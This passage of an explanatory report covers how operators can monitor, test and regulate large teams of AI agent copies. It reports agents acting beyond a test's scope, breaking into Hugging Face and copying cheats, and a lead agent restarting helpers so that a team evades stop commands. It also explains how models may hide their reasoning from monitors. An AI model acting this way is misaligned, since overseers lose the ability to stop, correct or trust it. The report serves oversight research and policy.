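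It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. One person working full-time would have needed about 400 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each.

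Random sampling would have been a poor way to find the four cases, which occurred about once in every 120 million transcripts. A random sample of one million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

The two-stage search found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it works. A search that caught only half of such cases would have found all four 6% of the time. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and other kinds of incident may be harder to recognise. The reviewer was also Claude, so it may share blind spots with the Claude models whose work it reviewed.

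The first search went wrong because it left out relevant transcripts. A better reviewer wouldn't have helped, since it can't find a fault in a transcript it never receives. An operator with thousands of agents needs a complete list of their runs and of what each agent could access, and somebody has to check that the list is complete.

### What copying makes easier

Copies are in some ways easier to supervise than the same number of employees. If a company finds that its 1,000 claims handlers misread a rule, it has to retrain each of them, and some will forget. An operator can correct all the copies at once by changing the instructions they receive, though it may have to restart copies that are already working.

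A bad correction also reaches every copy. An operator can reduce this risk by trying the new instructions on a small share of the copies first. The rest make a good comparison group, because they differ only in their instructions and tasks. If a correction cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, 500 tasks with the new instructions and 500 with the old ones are usually enough to show the improvement.

Operators can also replay an agent's run, which they can't do with a human employee's work. Suppose an agent deletes a folder it should have kept, and the operator has saved the agent's state from just before the deletion. The operator can restart 100 copies from that state. If 40 of them delete the folder, something in the situation makes the mistake likely. The operator can then remove one message or instruction at a time and see which change makes the deletion less common. If none of the 100 deletes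 the folder, the original agent probably made a rare mistake.

Replaying a team is harder. The operator needs the state of every agent and of the shared files, all saved at the same moment. If the agents dealt with customers or with other companies' software, the operator also has to simulate their replies, which may change the result.

Communication is easier to control among copies than among employees, who can talk over lunch. Copies exchange findings through files and messages, and an operator can record all of these and decide which copies may communicate. Splitting 1,000 agents into 50 groups of 20 cuts the number of pairs that can communicate from 499,500 to 9,500. A bad idea from one agent can then spread directly to 19 others instead of 999.

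Limits on communication between agents can determine whether misbehaviour dies out or spreads, as with an infection. If each agent that breaks a rule leads an average of 0.5 others to copy it, a single offender results in about two offenders in total, including the first. If the average is 1.5, the behaviour can spread through much of the team. Some agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied cheats that had been accepted, so an operator has good reason to keep groups small, even though this limits teamwork.

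The operator can also control copies by limiting computing power, because every copy needs some. This matters most when agents start copies themselves. If a lead agent starts ten helpers, each helper starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, the team has 1,111 agents, even though no agent started more than ten. A limit on the team's total tokens holds however the agents divide the work. But it works only on computers that the operator controls, and it has to be loose enough for the team to finish its job.

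Some writers doubt that any of this will help much in the long run. They argue that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of people will be as hard to understand and contain as a single system with the same abilities. That is plausible for a large group that interacts freely for a long time. But people don't have to start with such a group. They can get useful work from copies that never communicate, or fix a model's faults before letting its copies work together, neither of which would be possible with a single, much smarter system.

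### Testing one copy and testing a team

Developers test a model before releasing it, often by giving it each task a few times. Suppose it succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-protected network, once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who gives it 10 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing only failures. If 10,000 copies each try once, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and about ten are likely to. If the copies can tell that an attempt has worked and pass on the method, one success may be enough to let all of them do the task.

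Much more common behaviour can also be missed in a small sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who examined one of the 43 runs at random would have had a 79% chance of missing the behaviour, and examining three would have reduced that chance to about 50%.

Testing can't easily keep up with use on the scale of the Fermat run. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that 1.7 million actions will include, on average, no more than one of a particular harmful kind. It would need about 5 million trials without a failure, three times the number of actions in the run. For very rare behaviour, most of the evidence will come from monitoring models in use.

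Additional separate trials still wouldn't show how a team behaves. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. It may also have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone.

For example, every helper in a team of agents might stop when a person tells it to, but a lead agent instructed to keep the work going may start a replacement each time. Every agent would then pass a test of whether it obeys a stop command, even though the team keeps working.

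Agents can also cause harm together through behaviour that would be acceptable from any one of them. One agent requesting 50 pages a minute from a small company's website does no damage, but a thousand agents doing the same send 50,000 requests a minute and may take the site offline. Checking each agent separately would reveal nothing unusual, so someone also has to monitor the team's total effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that harmless quirks in single agents could compound into bad outcomes for a whole system.

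The results of a team test may depend on how the team is organised. Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but do worse when they have to deal with each other as long-lasting equals with their own goals. A test with one lead and many helpers may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a market or a shared software project.

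Team tests also provide less evidence for the money. If 1,000 copies in a run influence each other, the run is only one trial of how the team behaves. Testers need about 300 runs, none of which goes badly wrong, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs would. At $30 per million tokens, the Fermat run's 2 billion output tokens would cost $60,000, so 300 runs of that size would cost $18 million.

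Smaller tests can answer part of the question with far fewer resources. A tester can plant a first offence, rather than wait for a rare one to occur, and measure how the other agents react, as Vaid did. The tester can then combine the rate at which single copies misbehave with the rate at which others follow them. This gives only a rough estimate, which may be too low for groups much larger than those tested.

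### Why monitoring may become less reliable

Most of these safeguards need a monitor that can recognise misbehaviour. The monitor is usually another advanced AI agent, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reviews the monitored agent's actions and the reasoning that agent writes down as it plans. This reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it and help investigators understand an incident afterwards.

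In May 2026, UK AISI published a report on how this kind of oversight might weaken. The institute's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides oversight into testing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. The institute then used its pre-release tests of advanced models to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

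OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in November by studying how developers build models. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The second is controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which may make the text reveal less about how the model reaches its decisions.

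Models reasoned better without written steps if they were better at predicting text after their first stage of training. Some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. These are also common ways to make models more capable. OpenAI calls the measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

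The two reports used different methods and found change in the same direction, so their findings are less likely to be a quirk of one test. A monitor can still read an agent's commands, file changes and messages, so the reports don't imply that monitoring has stopped working.

Weaker monitoring matters more as the number of agents grows. If an operator runs ten times as many agents, and its monitor misses 10% of harmful actions instead of 5%, twenty times as many get past it. A sensible response is to rely more on limits that work even when nobody can read an agent's reasoning, such as isolation, restricted permissions and fixed budgets.

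### What the EU's code of practice covers

Large AI developers write safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will assess and respond to dangerous abilities. The European Union's code of practice and a California law specify subjects these frameworks must cover, but neither requires a developer to state how many copies it runs.

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a way to show that they follow these rules. The chairs who led the drafting expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the relevant part of the code.

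The code comes closest to discussing copying in its list of things that can create large-scale risk. The list includes scalability (with "parallelisation" as an example), a model's ability to replicate itself, access to more computing power, and collusion, conflict and other interactions between AI systems. Companies that sign the code must consider this list when they identify risks.

Under the code, a company may also choose to retest a model lightly once the computing power used to run it reaches a set level. The company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and must update it if a material change undermines the company's case that the risk is acceptable. One of the code's examples of such a change is an increase in the computing power used to run the model. Moving from ten copies to 10,000 could qualify if it greatly increased what the model could do, but the company would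 have to make that judgement itself.

Under the code, testers should get enough computing power for long, repeated and parallel runs. Their tests also have to match the way the company expects people to use the model, including the software around it. If a company plans to sell teams of 1,000 agents, that requirement arguably obliges it to test such teams, although the code does not mention team tests or team sizes.

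The code is also awkward to apply to a team of agents, because it covers companies that provide models and not those that build systems from them. A bank might assemble 5,000 agents from a model it rents. The model's developer should consider such uses as far as it can reasonably foresee them, but the bank has no duties under the code.

The code's security rules require companies to keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy of an unreleased model's weights. The register would help detect theft, but it doesn't show how many copies are running.

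The rules only partly cover internal use. Companies have to assess risks throughout development, and their report on a model must describe how they use it to develop, oversee or test other models. But the full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, or when something important changes, so a company might run thousands of copies internally for months after only lighter tests.

The AI Act gives regulators some room to consider the scale of a model's use. It presumes that a model needs the extra rules if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate other models on grounds such as scalability, number of users or access to tools, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These grounds could cover a small model that companies run in enormous numbers.

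### What California's SB 53 covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally".

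As enacted in September 2025, the law doesn't define "extensively". Its definitions, framework rules and reporting rules don't mention the number of copies or teams of agents. The 10^26 threshold counts the computing power used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, but not the computing power used to run it. Two otherwise similar companies therefore have the same duties even if one runs ten copies of a model and the other runs ten million.

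Companies have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal risk, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. The public can therefore read how a company plans to manage internal risk, but not the results of its assessments.

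A three-month schedule is also slow compared with how fast agent teams work. The Fermat run lasted just over a day, and the attack on Hugging Face grew within hours. The law sets shorter deadlines for critical safety incidents. Companies must report these within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

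These deadlines start only when the company finds out about the incident or its model's part in it. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so neither deadline would have started until then. Faster reporting depends on better monitoring inside the company.

The incidents that SB 53 covers mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. A large group of agents could break rules for days without meeting any of these definitions.

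California could change this. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. The department could suggest counting the computing power used to run models as well as to train them.

Britain has taken a less formal approach. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to help companies agree on technical practices that could later become standards, but it isn't asking for binding requirements.

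### What a rule about numbers could count

A limit on the number of copies would be hard to define. If an operator replaced 125 slow copies with one fast one, the total work done would fall, but by less than the number of copies. Operators can also start and stop copies from one minute to the next. Total computing power is a steadier measure, though it doesn't show what the copies are doing.

The number of agents that can influence each other may be more informative than the total number of copies. A laboratory with a team of 1,000 agents runs far fewer copies than a company that answers a million customers in separate conversations, but the laboratory's agents can share plans, build on each other's work and repeat each other's misbehaviour. A regulator could ask companies to report the size of their largest connected teams and what those teams have permission to do. The reported sizes would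 have to include helpers that the agents start themselves, so companies would need to keep count of those.
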